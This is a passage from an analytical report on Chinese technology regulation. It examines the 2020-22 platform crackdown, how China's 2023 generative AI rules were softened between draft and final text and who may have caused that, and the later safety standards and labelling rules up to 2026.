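Zhang draws a different lesson from the campaign, first in the 2022 article and then in the book *High Wire* (2024). In this account, China's leaders are powerful but generalists, so they leave regulation to agencies whose officials depend on them for promotion. When the leaders want an industry to grow, agencies do very little to regulate it, because getting tough would risk contradicting the leaders. Companies lobby to encourage this caution, hire former officials, fund academics who advise regulators, and sell early stakes to politically connected investors, who then have a reason to protect them. Censorship limits complaints from customers and workers, so the leaders learn of problems late, often after a crisis has begun.

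The agencies then go too far, because each wants to prove its loyalty and expand its powers, the courts rarely restrain it, and companies seldom resist. Leaders are also slow to learn of the harm this causes, and when they do, policy swings back. In *High Wire*, Zhang calls this the "dynamic pyramid model" and describes the system as hierarchical, volatile and fragile.

On this reading, the crackdown is evidence that companies had influence earlier. Regulators had much to correct in 2020 because they had let problems build up for years, partly at the companies' urging. Zhang's best example is the E-Commerce Law of 2018. The agencies that wrote the first draft emphasised regulation over growth. Companies lobbied hard against the draft and paid for scholars' projects and conferences. Alibaba and Tencent sent reports to Xi and Premier Li Keqiang through informal channels, and both leaders endorsed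 the view that the law should help the industry develop. After five years of debate, many of the stricter duties on platforms had disappeared or become much weaker.

Ride-hailing companies also got favourable rules. An early version of the 2016 rules required them to sign labour contracts with drivers, but the final version let them choose other kinds of agreement. Companies may even have helped set the national agenda. Zhang told The Wire China that Pony Ma of Tencent first proposed "Internet Plus", the 2015 plan to spread internet technology through the rest of the economy.

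These examples are stronger evidence of influence over particular clauses than over the state's general leniency. The leadership had its own reasons to be lenient, since growth had slowed after 2008 and it expected online business to create jobs and raise consumption. In its annual reports for 2018, 2019 and 2020, the State Council called for tolerant and cautious regulation, the last time five months before Jack Ma's speech. Under such instructions, regulators might have held back even if no company had lobbied them. Pony Ma's proposal weakens this argument a little, because it suggests that some of what the leaders wanted had come from companies.

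The other half of Zhang's account, that agencies overreach, is well supported. In January 2021 the central bank proposed breaking up dominant online payment companies, although it had no power to enforce the antitrust law and that law didn't allow break-ups for abuse of dominance. SAMR attached 16 requests to its Alibaba decision, some on subjects well outside antitrust, such as data protection. It then joined other regulators in summoning 34 technology companies and giving them a month to correct their conduct. That November the government raised the rank of SAMR's antitrust bureau and reportedly planned to expand its staff from about 40 to 150.

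The model's weakness is that it fits almost any outcome. A lax agency can be described as doing too little and a strict one as doing too much, but the model doesn't predict when an agency will switch from lax to strict or back. Explaining the timing requires a trigger, which Zhang identifies as Ma's speech. If regulators would otherwise have stayed lenient for longer, Ma influenced policy a great deal, though in the opposite direction to what he intended.

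### Xi's priorities and Beijing's confidence

The main rival explanation is that the regulators were carrying out Xi's wishes, and that slow information and bureaucratic ambition were secondary. It rests on a view of China under Xi as highly centralised, which a review of *High Wire* in the journal *Pacific Affairs* says many China watchers hold. Singer and Sheehan connect the campaign with Xi's "common prosperity" drive against inequality, the push for economic self-reliance and a heightened concern with political control around the party's centenary in 2021. In December 2020 the Politburo had already made preventing the excessive expansion of capital a priority.

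Ant had political problems apart from Ma's speech. A government investigation found that members of the political elite had invested in the company through a complicated ownership structure, and unease about this reportedly contributed to the decision to stop the sale. If so, Ant was hurt by having the kind of investor that Zhang describes as protecting a company.

Zhang accepts that politics played some part, but told Hendrix that most of the campaign came from genuine regulatory concern, since the government had no clear reason to bring down its national champion. The history of the cases partly supports this. The central bank had been pursuing Ant for two years, and JD.com's complaint against Alibaba was five years old. Both companies would probably have faced tighter rules eventually, whoever was in charge. But it took a decision by the top leadership to stop a share sale that the securities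 regulator had helped along, and worries about online lending can't explain a ban on tutoring companies. The old complaints explain why regulators had cases ready, but the leadership's politics better explain why so many cases came at once and why they spread so far.

Singer and Sheehan use their theory of a cycle in Chinese AI policy to explain why the leaders felt able to take the risk. In their account, Beijing tightens control when it believes the country is technologically and economically strong, and relaxes control and looks to technology for growth when it believes the country is weak. Beijing had grounds for confidence in 2020 and 2021. Chinese companies dominated the world market in facial recognition, China published more AI research than any other country, and the economy grew by 8.4 per cent in 2021.

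The theory fits the later part of the campaign better than its beginning. The authorities stopped Ant's share sale and opened the Alibaba case in 2020, when the economy grew by only 2.3 per cent because of the pandemic. The strong figures for 2021 may have encouraged the leaders to widen a campaign already under way. It is also unclear why a lead in facial recognition would make them more willing to confront an online lender. High share prices seem more relevant, since they suggested that the companies could absorb heavy losses. The theory also rests on very few turning points, which makes it hard to test. But if it is even partly right, regulation can loosen or tighten for reasons unrelated to what companies ask for.

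### Why the campaign eased

Zhang told Hendrix that the crackdown lasted about 18 months, with clear signs of easing from early 2022. In March of that year Liu He's committee, which had cleared the way for action against Ant in 2020, promised to finish "rectifying" the big platforms as soon as possible. The easing was uneven, since the Didi fine and the final deepfake rule came later. In July 2023 financial regulators fined Ant 7.12 billion yuan, and the central bank announced that the platform companies had fixed most of the prominent problems in their financial businesses.

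The crackdown cost technology companies more than a trillion dollars in market value, according to Project Syndicate's *Angela Huyue Zhang Says More*, and Alibaba lost more than three quarters of its value. Singer and Sheehan put China's economic growth at 3.1 per cent in 2022, amid a property crisis and protests against pandemic lockdowns. Youth unemployment reached 21.3 per cent in June 2023. American controls on advanced chips in October 2022 and the release of ChatGPT that November had also made Chinese AI look vulnerable.

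The first signs of easing came months before the chip controls and ChatGPT, so neither can have started it. Investor losses and slowing growth are likelier causes, though the chip controls and ChatGPT later gave officials a further reason to be lenient on AI. Regulators may also have eased off because they had got most of what they wanted. Alibaba had promised to change its conduct, and Ant was reorganising.

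There is little evidence that the companies persuaded the state to end the crackdown. In public they thanked regulators and promised to do better. They may have complained in private, and officials would have had good reason to listen once share prices had collapsed. But prices fell because investors sold, mostly to protect their money rather than to change Chinese policy. If the losses influenced the leadership, the companies benefited from pressure they hadn't organised.

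The crackdown seems to have had a lasting effect on officials. Zhang told The Wire China that regulators became more reluctant to act because they remembered the damage and the market was still fragile. In December 2023 the agency that oversees video games published draft rules that lawyers had largely expected, but investors reacted far more strongly than the agency had anticipated. Companies benefit from the resulting caution whether or not they lobby for it.

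They also kept most of their market power. Alibaba and Didi lost a little market share, but few new competitors appeared, and the new data rules burdened small companies more than large ones. In The Strategist's *Chinese innovation, regulation and AI*, Zhang argues that the big companies gained so much power while regulation was lax that changing the competitive landscape would now be extremely difficult. By January 2025 regulators were beginning another round of platform regulation, according to Caixin's *Tightening the Rule Book to Make China’s Internet Platforms Fairer* (2025), this time with more emphasis on clear rules and transparent algorithms than on curbing expansion.

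### How much of this applies to AI

AI companies can conclude from the crackdown that the party-state can act against any of them, however valuable the company or well connected its owners. This probably affects how they lobby. After what happened to Ma, a founder has good reason to complain about AI rules privately, so a lack of public opposition is weak evidence that companies aren't pressing for changes.

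The campaign is poor evidence that companies have no say in the terms of a rule. SAMR softened its antitrust guidelines while investigating Alibaba, and the CAC dropped several technical duties from its algorithm rule in the same year it acted against Didi. A state trying to be as strict as possible would not have made these changes, even if companies had little to do with them.

Finance also differs from AI because the central bank might have had to pay for a collapse of Ant, which gave it a direct interest in restraining the company. No agency faces a comparable bill if a chatbot causes harm. Zhang, in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that the state invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys from them, which weakens its commitment to strict rules. When Zhang wrote in early 2024, harms such as job losses and misinformation had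 not yet become serious threats to stability. Zhang therefore expected regulators to be lenient with AI companies, and warned that they might fall behind until an accident occurred. In *The Platform State*, a 2026 Sinica interview, Zhang still described a light touch for generative AI, but a different approach to AI in machines such as robots and cars.

Regulation of online content has never followed this pattern of neglect and then overreaction. The CAC temporarily blocked downloads of ByteDance's news app in 2018, in the middle of the lax years, and later began regulating algorithms before they had caused anything like a financial crisis. Laws from the lax years also differed by subject. The E-Commerce Law took five years and gave companies many chances to argue. The Cybersecurity Law took about one year and allowed only formal consultation, because the leaders saw it as a national security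 matter and wanted it quickly. How much companies can shape an AI rule may therefore depend largely on whether the leaders see the rule as economic policy or as security.

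## The 2023 generative AI rules: what was softened, and who softened them

The 2023 generative AI measures mattered to both the economy and political security. ChatGPT could answer political questions in words no censor had read. Zhang notes that by February 2023 Chinese officials had told Tencent and Ant Group not to build it into their apps. But Chinese companies were also racing to produce a rival, and in March Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to a limited number of invited users.

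On 11 April the CAC published strict draft rules for generative AI services. The CAC and six other agencies issued the final text, with much lighter requirements for companies, on 10 July and made it public three days later. *China's censors back down on generative AI*, published by MERICS, a German research institute that specialises in China, counts the regulation among the most heavily amended in the CAC's history. The agencies finished it in three months, compared with four for the rule on recommendation algorithms and ten for the deepfake rule.

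Baidu and other companies reportedly lobbied for the changes. But scholars and lawyers asked for many of the same changes, other ministries had joined the process, and the economy was weak. The CAC might have softened the rules even if the companies had not lobbied.

### What the April draft demanded

In DigiChina's *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a collection of expert comments from April 2023, Sheehan explains that the deepfake rule covered text, but its drafters were thinking mainly of sound and images. Once chatbots had tens of millions of users, the CAC rushed out duties better suited to text, including a requirement that generated content be "true and accurate".

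No developer could guarantee that a model's output would always be true. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, composes answers using patterns learned from huge amounts of text. Those answers are sometimes fluent but false, an error known as a hallucination. The draft also required companies to ensure the "veracity, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" of their training data, much of which came from the open internet. Helen Toner, a researcher then on OpenAI's board, predicted in the DigiChina collection that Chinese developers would struggle to assemble large enough datasets.

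On 11 May, the day after the comment period ended, lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun published their objections in *Highlights of the Draft Measures* (Duan, Cai and Zou, 2023). They doubted that companies could meet a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. It is hard to trace such content to its source in the data and to retrain a model so that it never produces the content again. They also questioned whether a company should be responsible for everything its chatbot wrote, since users can get around the safeguards.

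Small companies had a further problem, according to *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*, Sun and Zeng's analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, an American think tank. Many build their services on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. The developers of these models often don't disclose their training data, so a company using one could hardly vouch for the data.

### The draft and the final text compared

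Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) translated the whole draft in *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces a full translation of the final text in *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). The main differences between the two texts are below, with article numbers in brackets.

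| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 | Effect on companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Research, development and use of generative AI, and services to the public (2) | Services to the public; research and internal use exempt (2) | Looser, or at least clearer |
| Training data | Ensure truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity (7) | Take "effective measures" to improve them (7) | Looser |
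| Generated content | Must be true and accurate (4) | "Effective measures" to improve accuracy and reliability (4) | Looser |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | All public services, before launch (6) | Services that can sway public opinion or mobilise society (17) | Looser |
| Forbidden content | Prevent a repeat within three months, by retraining or similar means (15) | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to regulators (14) | No deadline, but a new duty to report |
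| User profiling | Ban on profiling from users' inputs and usage (11) | No specific ban (11) | Looser |
| Real-name registration | Required (9) | Not mentioned | Looser on its face |
| Excessive reliance and addiction | Protect all users (10) | Protect minors (10) | Looser |
| Penalties where other laws set none | Fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan; suspension or termination of service (20) | No fine; suspension of service (21) | Looser on its face |
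| Promotion of industry | One article on innovation and secure tools (3) | Three articles, also covering chips, computing power and public data (3, 5, 6) | More support, but few firm commitments |
| Information for regulators | Describe data, annotation and algorithms on request (17) | Explain them during inspections and give technical and data support (19) | Shorter list, stronger duty |
| Officials' duty of secrecy | None | Protect commercial secrets and other confidential information (19) | New protection |

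The exemption for research and internal use looks like the largest concession. MERICS considers it the most important change, because it frees applications such as medical diagnosis and factory automation from the rules. Part of the exemption only clarified the draft, though. The English translation of the draft appears to cover research by itself, but Sun and Zeng argue that the Chinese original applied only if the developer also served the public. Toner noticed that all the later articles referred only to providers of products and services. The draft left unclear whether a company that bought a chatbot for its own staff was part of "the public", and the final text settled this in companies' favour.

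Under the draft rules, inaccurate training data could by itself have put a company in breach, but the final text only requires companies to take effective steps to improve the data. Zhang compares this change to a move from strict liability, where fault doesn't matter, towards a negligence standard.

The final text no longer states that the security assessment must come before launch, but officials continued to treat it much like a licence. The change therefore helped companies less than it appears, at least those with public chatbots. Officials decide which services can sway public opinion and so need an assessment, and a general chatbot is an obvious candidate. Lawyers whom Zhang cites found the assessment considerably more demanding than those for ordinary online services. Two weeks before the measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store.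 Sun and Zeng write in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, a second analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, that eleven companies had reportedly completed their filings and "received approval" by 4 September.

Companies gained more from the change to the retraining clause. The draft applied to any content that broke the measures, potentially including mere inaccuracies, and set a deadline for companies to prevent it from recurring. The final text applies only to illegal content and drops the deadline, but it keeps retraining among the remedies and adds a requirement that companies report illegal content to the authorities.

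Deleting the duty to register users' real names may have changed little. Jia and Wang (2023) concluded in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known* that people could now technically use chatbots anonymously. Duan, Cai and Jin warned in Han Kun's commentary on the final text that other rules might still require companies to check identities. Their reading is safer because the deleted clause had merely applied the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force.

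The drafters may also have deleted the fine to tidy the law rather than to please companies. The fine would have applied only where no other law set a penalty, and it was too small to worry a company like Baidu. The final text still refers violations to the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law, and Didi's fine had already shown how much a company could lose in a data case. You Chuanman, a regulation scholar in Shenzhen, said in Bloomberg's *China Unveils Final Version of Generative AI Rules* (2023) that the final text put more emphasis on existing legal tools.

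Removing the ban on profiling had clearer commercial value. Companies could now build profiles of users from what they typed and how they used a service, within the limits of privacy law. Duan, Cai and Jin also thought that the revised privacy article left more room for using conversations to improve models. But the article also bars companies from collecting unnecessary personal information and requires them to deal promptly with users' requests to see, correct or delete their data.

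The new articles on industry mostly list what the state wants to encourage, such as shared computing resources, public collections of training data and Chinese participation in international rules. They also promise "tolerant and cautious" regulation, returning to the formula the State Council used before the crackdown. Zhang thinks the measures matter mainly as a signal that the leadership wanted the industry to grow. But Zhang also points out that the agencies weakened that signal by adding "interim" to the title, which leaves them free to change course.

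Companies got much less on political content. The final text still requires them to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibits content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. It also still holds them responsible as producers of what their systems generate, despite the lawyers' objection. They must now sign service agreements with registered users, but Sun and Zeng doubt that a company could use such an agreement to pass all its liability to the user.

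### What companies must show inspectors

Article 17 of the draft required companies to provide, when regulators asked, any necessary information that could affect users' trust or choices. This included the source, scale, type and quality of the training data, the rules for labeling data by hand, the scale and type of the labeled data, and the basic algorithms and technical systems. The article did not make clear whether companies would give this information to regulators or publish it for users.

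Article 19 of the final text moved most of this list into a duty to cooperate with inspections. A company must explain the source, scale and type of its training data, its annotation rules and how its algorithms work. It must also give inspectors the necessary technical, data and other support. The translation that AGORA reproduces has "models" instead of "scale", but the Chinese text, available from C-CSA (2024), clearly means "scale".

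Commentators disagreed about whether this change favored companies. Duan, Cai and Jin treated the removal of Article 17 as easing the transparency duty, but did not mention that most of its list had reappeared in Article 19. Bloomberg listed Article 19 as a new provision on government data requests. Sun and Zeng called it narrower but stricter, because companies would now have to provide their actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft had asked for descriptions.

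Sun and Zeng are right that the duty became stricter, but they probably overstate what companies must hand over. Under the Chinese text, companies must "explain" their data sources and algorithms. Inspectors could demand the data itself only under the separate duty to give necessary support, and the article doesn't specifically require a company to surrender its model. But it doesn't let the company decide what support is necessary, or limit how often officials may inspect, how much notice they must give or what they may copy.

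The shorter list is only a small gain for companies. It omits the quality of the data, the amount of annotated data and the technical systems, but it ends in "etc.", so officials can probably still ask about them. The duty's purpose also broadened. The draft tied it to information that mattered to users, whereas the final text lets officials ask questions as part of their general oversight.

The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms already contained a similar duty. Article 19 added a list of subjects that chatbot companies would have to explain.

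In return, Article 19 requires inspectors to protect any state secrets, commercial secrets, private matters and personal information they learn about, and not to leak them or unlawfully provide them to others. The duty also covers outside bodies and experts who take part in inspections or security assessments. This matters to AI companies because their choice of data and training methods may be very valuable to competitors.

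The measures set no penalty for an official who breaks the duty of secrecy and give companies no complaint procedure. Because they prohibit only "unlawful" sharing, they may also allow one agency to pass information to another. Companies had good reason to want a secrecy clause, but no published source shows that they asked for one, and the drafters could have taken it from other Chinese rules.

If the companies had dictated the changes, the duty to help inspectors would presumably have been weakened, like most of the others. The CAC may have kept it strong because it had relaxed those other duties. A regulator that no longer demands accurate data has to find out whether a company's measures are effective, so it needs to see how the company works.

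### Thirteen days

The comment period closed on 10 May, and the CAC approved the final version internally on 23 May, according to Sun and Zeng. That left officials eight full working days to read the last comments, decide which to accept, rewrite a regulation of some 20 articles and prepare it for approval. They could hardly have done all this unless they started before the deadline.

The CAC most likely began revising the draft while comments were still coming in. Critics had spent much of the 42 days since the draft appeared explaining what was wrong with it. On 8 May, the state newspaper *China Daily* ran a feature with the views of three experts, including Liu (2023, *Time to specify AI service management norms*). Officials could also hear from scholars at roundtables and from companies in private. People with regular access to the CAC, including scholars as well as government relations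 staff from large companies, had an advantage over anyone who sent a written comment on the last day.

The date of approval also rules out some possible causes, provided the text didn't change afterwards. Jia and Wang note that on 12 July, the day before the new rules appeared, Premier Li Qiang met leading internet companies and encouraged them, and the NDRC endorsed several of their technology projects. These events show the government's mood that week, but they came seven weeks after the CAC's approval. Sun and Zeng suggest that two lists of planned standards, which TC260 published between May and July, may have influenced some changes. If so, people inside the government must have known TC260's plans before the CAC's approval, early in that period.

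However, the text may have changed after 23 May. The seven agencies issued the measures 48 days later, and the six besides the CAC may have used that time to negotiate. If the articles on industry were added then, the NDRC or the science ministry would be the most likely author. If they were already in the text on 23 May, the CAC had either consulted the ministries earlier or written the articles itself. The version approved on 23 May would settle this, but it isn't public.

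### The evidence that companies lobbied

Singer and Sheehan make the most direct claim, writing that major technology companies, and Baidu in particular, "quietly lobbied" for changes to the draft. Baidu had a motive, since it had announced Ernie Bot before most of its rivals had a product, and the draft would have made it very hard to open the chatbot to the public. Sheehan has also interviewed many people involved in Chinese AI policy, so the claim deserves some weight.

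But Singer and Sheehan say that the companies wanted changes similar to those scholars were suggesting, and that the final text reflects many of "these experts' suggestions". They do not attribute any particular change to Baidu. The lobbying probably happened, but its effect is uncertain.

Sun and Zeng write that several significant changes "appear attributable" to feedback from industry and legal experts, including Baidu, the phone maker Xiaomi, and the facial recognition companies SenseTime, Yitu, Megvii and CloudWalk. They also list research institutes under MIIT and similar bodies. They relied partly on public statements about the draft as a guide to what the companies had probably told the CAC. This method is reasonable, but it can't show which comments persuaded the officials.

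Other accounts agree but add little evidence. Bloomberg described the measures as the product of months of consultation between government and industry. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* gives consultation with industry as the likely reason for the lighter duties. Duan, Cai and Jin also thought the final text reflected many comments from the industry and the public. Lawyers who advise technology companies are well placed to know what their clients wanted, but they also have an interest in showing that comments influence the rules.

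Alice Zhu, a partner at the law firm Fangda who has represented Alibaba, said that some influential technology companies had succeeded in changing policies at the draft stage. The remark appears in The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules*, a New York Times article from early 2026. The article then describes the 2023 measures as though they were an example, but it doesn't quote Zhu as saying so. Zhu's experience makes it more likely that companies influenced some drafts, but it doesn't establish that they changed the draft of the 2023 measures.

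Companies could also influence the outcome through technical standards. Baidu, SenseTime, Xiaomi and the games company NetEase were among more than 40 organisations that drafted China's first industry standards for assessing generative AI products. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology introduced these standards while the CAC was still considering the measures. Sun and Zeng regard such drafting groups as a way for large companies to reach policymakers together. A company helping to draft the standards could explain to ministry researchers why no test could certify that a model's output was always true, and the researchers could then repeat the point to the CAC as their own advice.

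### Scholars and lawyers asked for the same changes

In at least one case, the new wording resembles what scholars had proposed, which is consistent with expert advice having caused the softening. A group of seven Chinese scholars objected that the draft treated every generative AI service as capable of swaying the public. They proposed requiring security assessments only for services that actually had this capacity, and Article 17 of the final text contains the same limit. No company request on this point is on record, although companies would have welcomed the change.

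Experts also pushed hard for changes to the training data rules. MERICS reports that Chinese AI specialists had called for major revisions to the clauses that required companies to guarantee accuracy. Singer and Sheehan describe roundtables and articles in which scholars proposed specific amendments, and call the resistance unprecedented. Foreign specialists found the same faults within weeks of the draft's publication, without any known contact with Baidu. The faults were so obvious that the CAC would probably have heard about them even if the companies had not lobbied.

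The scholars may still have been repeating the companies' arguments. The listed contributors to a publication by the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led forum on internet policy, include employees of Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, SenseTime and the AI start-up Zhipu, as well as Zhang Linghan and Zhao Jingwu, two law scholars who work on AI regulation. Working on the same publication is a weak connection, and it doesn't show that any scholar repeated a company's arguments about the draft. But it illustrates how easily academics who advise regulators can learn from engineers what models can do.

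Scholars also had their own reasons to want a milder rule. Zhang Linghan titled an analysis of China's approach "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (Singer and Sheehan's translation). Someone who believes that could oppose an impossible standard without a company's encouragement. The argument was also well suited to persuading the CAC, because it presented slower technological progress as a security problem.

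### The ministries and the rise of the NDRC

If ministries bargained over the rules, the final text should contain provisions that fit the duties of the agencies that signed late. The extra signatures alone are weak evidence of bargaining, because other agencies had also signed the two earlier rules with the CAC, as Sheehan records. The group of agencies changed in 2023 and now included the NDRC, the education ministry and MOST.

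The articles on industry match the newcomers' responsibilities. Computing infrastructure, chips and the opening of public data are matters for economic planners and science officials, and have little to do with controlling online speech. The agencies also added the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress to the measures' legal basis. Sun and Zeng observe that promoting AI is the job of agencies other than the CAC, such as the NDRC, MOST and MIIT. One or more of them therefore quite likely asked for these provisions.

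Singer and Sheehan see the measures as a sign of the NDRC's broader rise. The NDRC was the second agency to sign, and they explain that the order of signatures is one measure of an agency's influence. The NDRC also promoted evaluations of whether new regulations fit economic policy, including their effect on business sentiment. Singer and Sheehan believe the party had recognised that it couldn't sustain policies aimed only at control. The CAC kept its authority over content but now had to share AI policy with an agency whose main concern was growth.

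The order of signatures is weaker evidence than some accounts suggest. The China Project, for example, infers an emphasis on innovation from the NDRC and MOST appearing above MIIT and the police ministry. But the education ministry also appears above MOST and MIIT, though it has a much smaller role in AI policy, so the order may just follow protocol. The NDRC's decision to sign and the articles in its field are better signs of its influence.

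The ministries are harder to connect with the deletions. No published record shows the NDRC objecting to the three-month deadline or the ban on profiling. The NDRC might have opposed anything that slowed the industry down, and MIIT could have relied on its own research institutes, which also submitted views. The NDRC's rise helped companies even if they had nothing to do with it. A company that complained about the cost of a rule could now hope that a powerful ministry would make the same complaint inside the government.

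### Growth, ChatGPT and chips

The remaining explanation is that China's leaders wanted a milder rule for economic and strategic reasons. The economic slowdown, ChatGPT and the American chip controls had already shaken Beijing's confidence by the end of 2022. Property investment was down by 10 per cent, and some local governments were so short of money that they couldn't pay salaries. Singer and Sheehan note that the chip controls did only modest damage at first, because Chinese companies had stockpiled chips and the American chip designer Nvidia designed new ones that complied with the controls, but nobody in Beijing could be sure of that at the time.

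If this explanation is right, other policies should have softened too, and some did. In September 2023 the CAC proposed relaxing its rules on sending data abroad so that most ordinary business transfers would no longer need a security assessment. Zhang presents this as part of an effort to restore investors' confidence, but also says the CAC was responding to mounting complaints from businesses and investors, so leaders were not acting entirely on their own initiative.

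The slowdown, ChatGPT and the chip controls all came before the CAC's very strict draft of April 2023, so they can't by themselves explain why the agency approved a milder text six weeks later. Something must have made it give these concerns more weight in the meantime.

The leadership itself may have softened the rules. On 28 April the Politburo called for paying attention to the development of general-purpose AI, creating an environment that encouraged innovation, and preventing risks. The statement came 17 days after the draft and 25 days before the CAC's approval, so it could well have pushed officials towards a compromise. The revised text balances "development and security" in a similar way. But a general instruction to encourage innovation did not specify deleting a retraining deadline or narrowing a security assessment. Somebody who understood the draft's practical effects had to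 identify the clauses that would do the most harm.

Comparison with 2021 suggests that the political climate mattered a great deal. Technology companies already had large government relations departments when the CAC was finishing its rule on recommendation algorithms, yet that rule's fines and its duties to workers became stricter between draft and final text. In 2023, the fine was dropped from the generative AI rules and most duties became lighter. MERICS notes that generative AI was one of the first AI fields the CAC had regulated amid intense competition with the United States, which explains the change more convincingly than 18 months of improvement in the companies' lobbying. Strict rules on generative AI conflicted with the state's own ambitions, so officials had more reason to listen to objections.

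### Which changes the companies may have caused

Companies needed the softer duties on truth and accuracy more than any other change, but these are poor evidence of company influence. Scholars, lawyers and foreign observers all criticised the original wording, and no developer could have complied with it. The leaders wanted Chinese chatbots that could compete with ChatGPT, so they had little choice but to change it. Even if Baidu had said nothing, the CAC would very probably have moved to a standard based on effort. It would probably have changed the three-month deadline too, though this is slightly less certain.

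The removal of the profiling ban is a better candidate for company influence. It was useful to companies and did not make the models more accurate or easier to build. The Han Kun lawyers had described the ban in their May commentary without objecting to it, and the scholars' known proposals concerned other clauses. There was also a precedent in the E-Commerce Law, which, according to Zhang, lost most of its eight draft data-protection provisions after companies lobbied. But no document shows any company asking the CAC to drop the profiling ban. The CAC's lawyers may have decided that the Personal Information Protection Law already covered profiling.

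Companies may also have influenced how much the CAC softened the rules. It could, for example, have extended the three-month deadline to six months, or kept the duty to prevent addiction among adults. Baidu knew better than any official how long retraining took and what it cost. Evidence about either could easily have persuaded the CAC to delete a clause it had only meant to adjust, though this too is a guess.

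Any influence companies had was over the terms of the rules, and it was greatest where their interests coincided with the state's wish for a strong AI industry. On political content and inspections, where the state wanted control, they gained very little beyond a promise of confidentiality. There is no sign that they prevented the state from regulating or tried to. They didn't change the type of legal instrument either. The final text was still an administrative measure, enforced largely through the CAC's existing registry, and a technical standard then filled in much of the detail.

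Some of the companies' advantage came from their position rather than their actions. The state depended on companies such as Baidu and Alibaba to build a Chinese rival to ChatGPT, and officials could see this without being lobbied. That dependence gave the companies some power, but it doesn't count as influence under the counterfactual test.

The companies' comments to the CAC, the version approved on 23 May, and the other ministries' opinions on the draft would help to separate these causes. A submission from Baidu asking the CAC to drop the profiling ban, before anyone else had raised the matter, would be strong evidence of influence. A ministry's letter proposing the same deletion for its own reasons would count against it.

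## Standards, a delayed AI law and the companion chatbot rules, 2023 to 2026

Later rules help show whether the softening of the 2023 generative AI measures was a one-off, produced by a weak economy and the shock of ChatGPT. Between October 2023 and April 2026, the authorities produced a technical standard for chatbots, a rule on labelling AI content and a rule on AI companions, while a general AI law was repeatedly delayed. The companion rule is the best test of the four because several observers predicted in writing which of its clauses would be softened.

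### Turning the 2023 measures into tests

The 2023 measures required companies to take "effective measures" to improve their training data and their chatbots' answers, but did not define what counted as effective. TC260 did so in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which it released as a draft in October 2023 and as a finished technical document on 29 February 2024. After a further draft in May 2024, SAMR published the requirements in 2025 as a national standard with the same title, which took effect on 1 November that year.

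Under the February 2024 version, a company must check a sample of a source's content before collecting text from it, and may not use the source if more than 5 per cent of the content is illegal or harmful. It must then inspect at least 4,000 items of its training data by hand, and 96 per cent of them must pass. It must also use keyword filters or software classifiers to check at least a tenth of all the data, and 98 per cent of that must pass.

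The finished model has to pass tests too. The company writes a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, from inciting subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. It tests the model on at least 1,000 of them, and 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer. Without the 5 per cent limit, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything near Chinese politics or history.

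These tests are laborious, but engineers can pass them, whereas they could not have met the April 2023 demand that all output be true. A company that scores 90 per cent meets the standard, even if its chatbot sometimes gets things wrong.

The October draft also required companies to keep a blacklist of data sources and banned training on anything from them. ChinAI cites the removal of this clause from later versions as a sign that companies can push back. The concession was small, because the October draft would have blacklisted sources with more than 5 per cent illegal or harmful content, and the February version still bans companies from using such sources, though they no longer have to keep a list.

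Other changes made the document stricter. According to Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers*, the February version tightened the requirement that training data come from lawful sources. It also added a clause on supply-chain security, which serves the interests of a government worried about American chip controls more than those of any chatbot company.

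The national standard largely repeats the February document, according to ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*. It is only "recommended" and has no legal force of its own, but companies can hardly ignore it because regulators use these requirements to judge the security assessments that public chatbots need.

Companies often help to write such documents. The Cyber Security Association of China's 2025 guideline on generative AI for minors, which builds on the TC260 standard, lists among its drafters the computer maker Lenovo, an education subsidiary of NetEase, a maker of children's smartwatches and two large law firms. Companies aren't the only participants in TC260, though. Its new working group on AI safety recently admitted Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that specialises in the subject. A list of drafters, whether for TC260's standard or any other, can't show who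 had the blacklist removed.

### Labels and a voluntary pledge

Companies gained less from the labelling rule. The CAC published the draft alone in September 2024, then issued the final text in March 2025 with MIIT, the police ministry and the broadcasting regulator. Both versions required visible labels on AI-generated content and hidden labels in each file's metadata, and both made platforms responsible for checking what users upload.

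Companies did get clearer instructions. Under the deepfake rule, they had waited months for TC260's guide on how to mark content. This time SAMR's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025) was ready before the final rule came out, and both took effect on 1 September 2025. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) reports that China's AI policy community called the timing a "pioneering breakthrough". Unlike the chatbot standard, the labelling standard is mandatory. Companies presumably preferred six months' notice and a detailed method to a vague duty, but the officials who had to enforce the rule presumably did too.

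In December 2024, between the two labelling texts, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and DeepSeek, signed AI safety commitments. They promised, among other things, to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour before release, protect their data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do.

The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, where MIIT's think tank runs the secretariat, drafted and published the commitments. The text is therefore partly a private promise and partly a government product, though not an order. It is unclear how much of it the companies wrote, but they had little reason to object, since it carries no penalties and resembles promises that Western developers had already made. A binding rule soon followed the alliance's earlier pledge on recommendation algorithms, which is a reason not to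 read the commitments as a substitute for regulation.

### The AI law that keeps slipping

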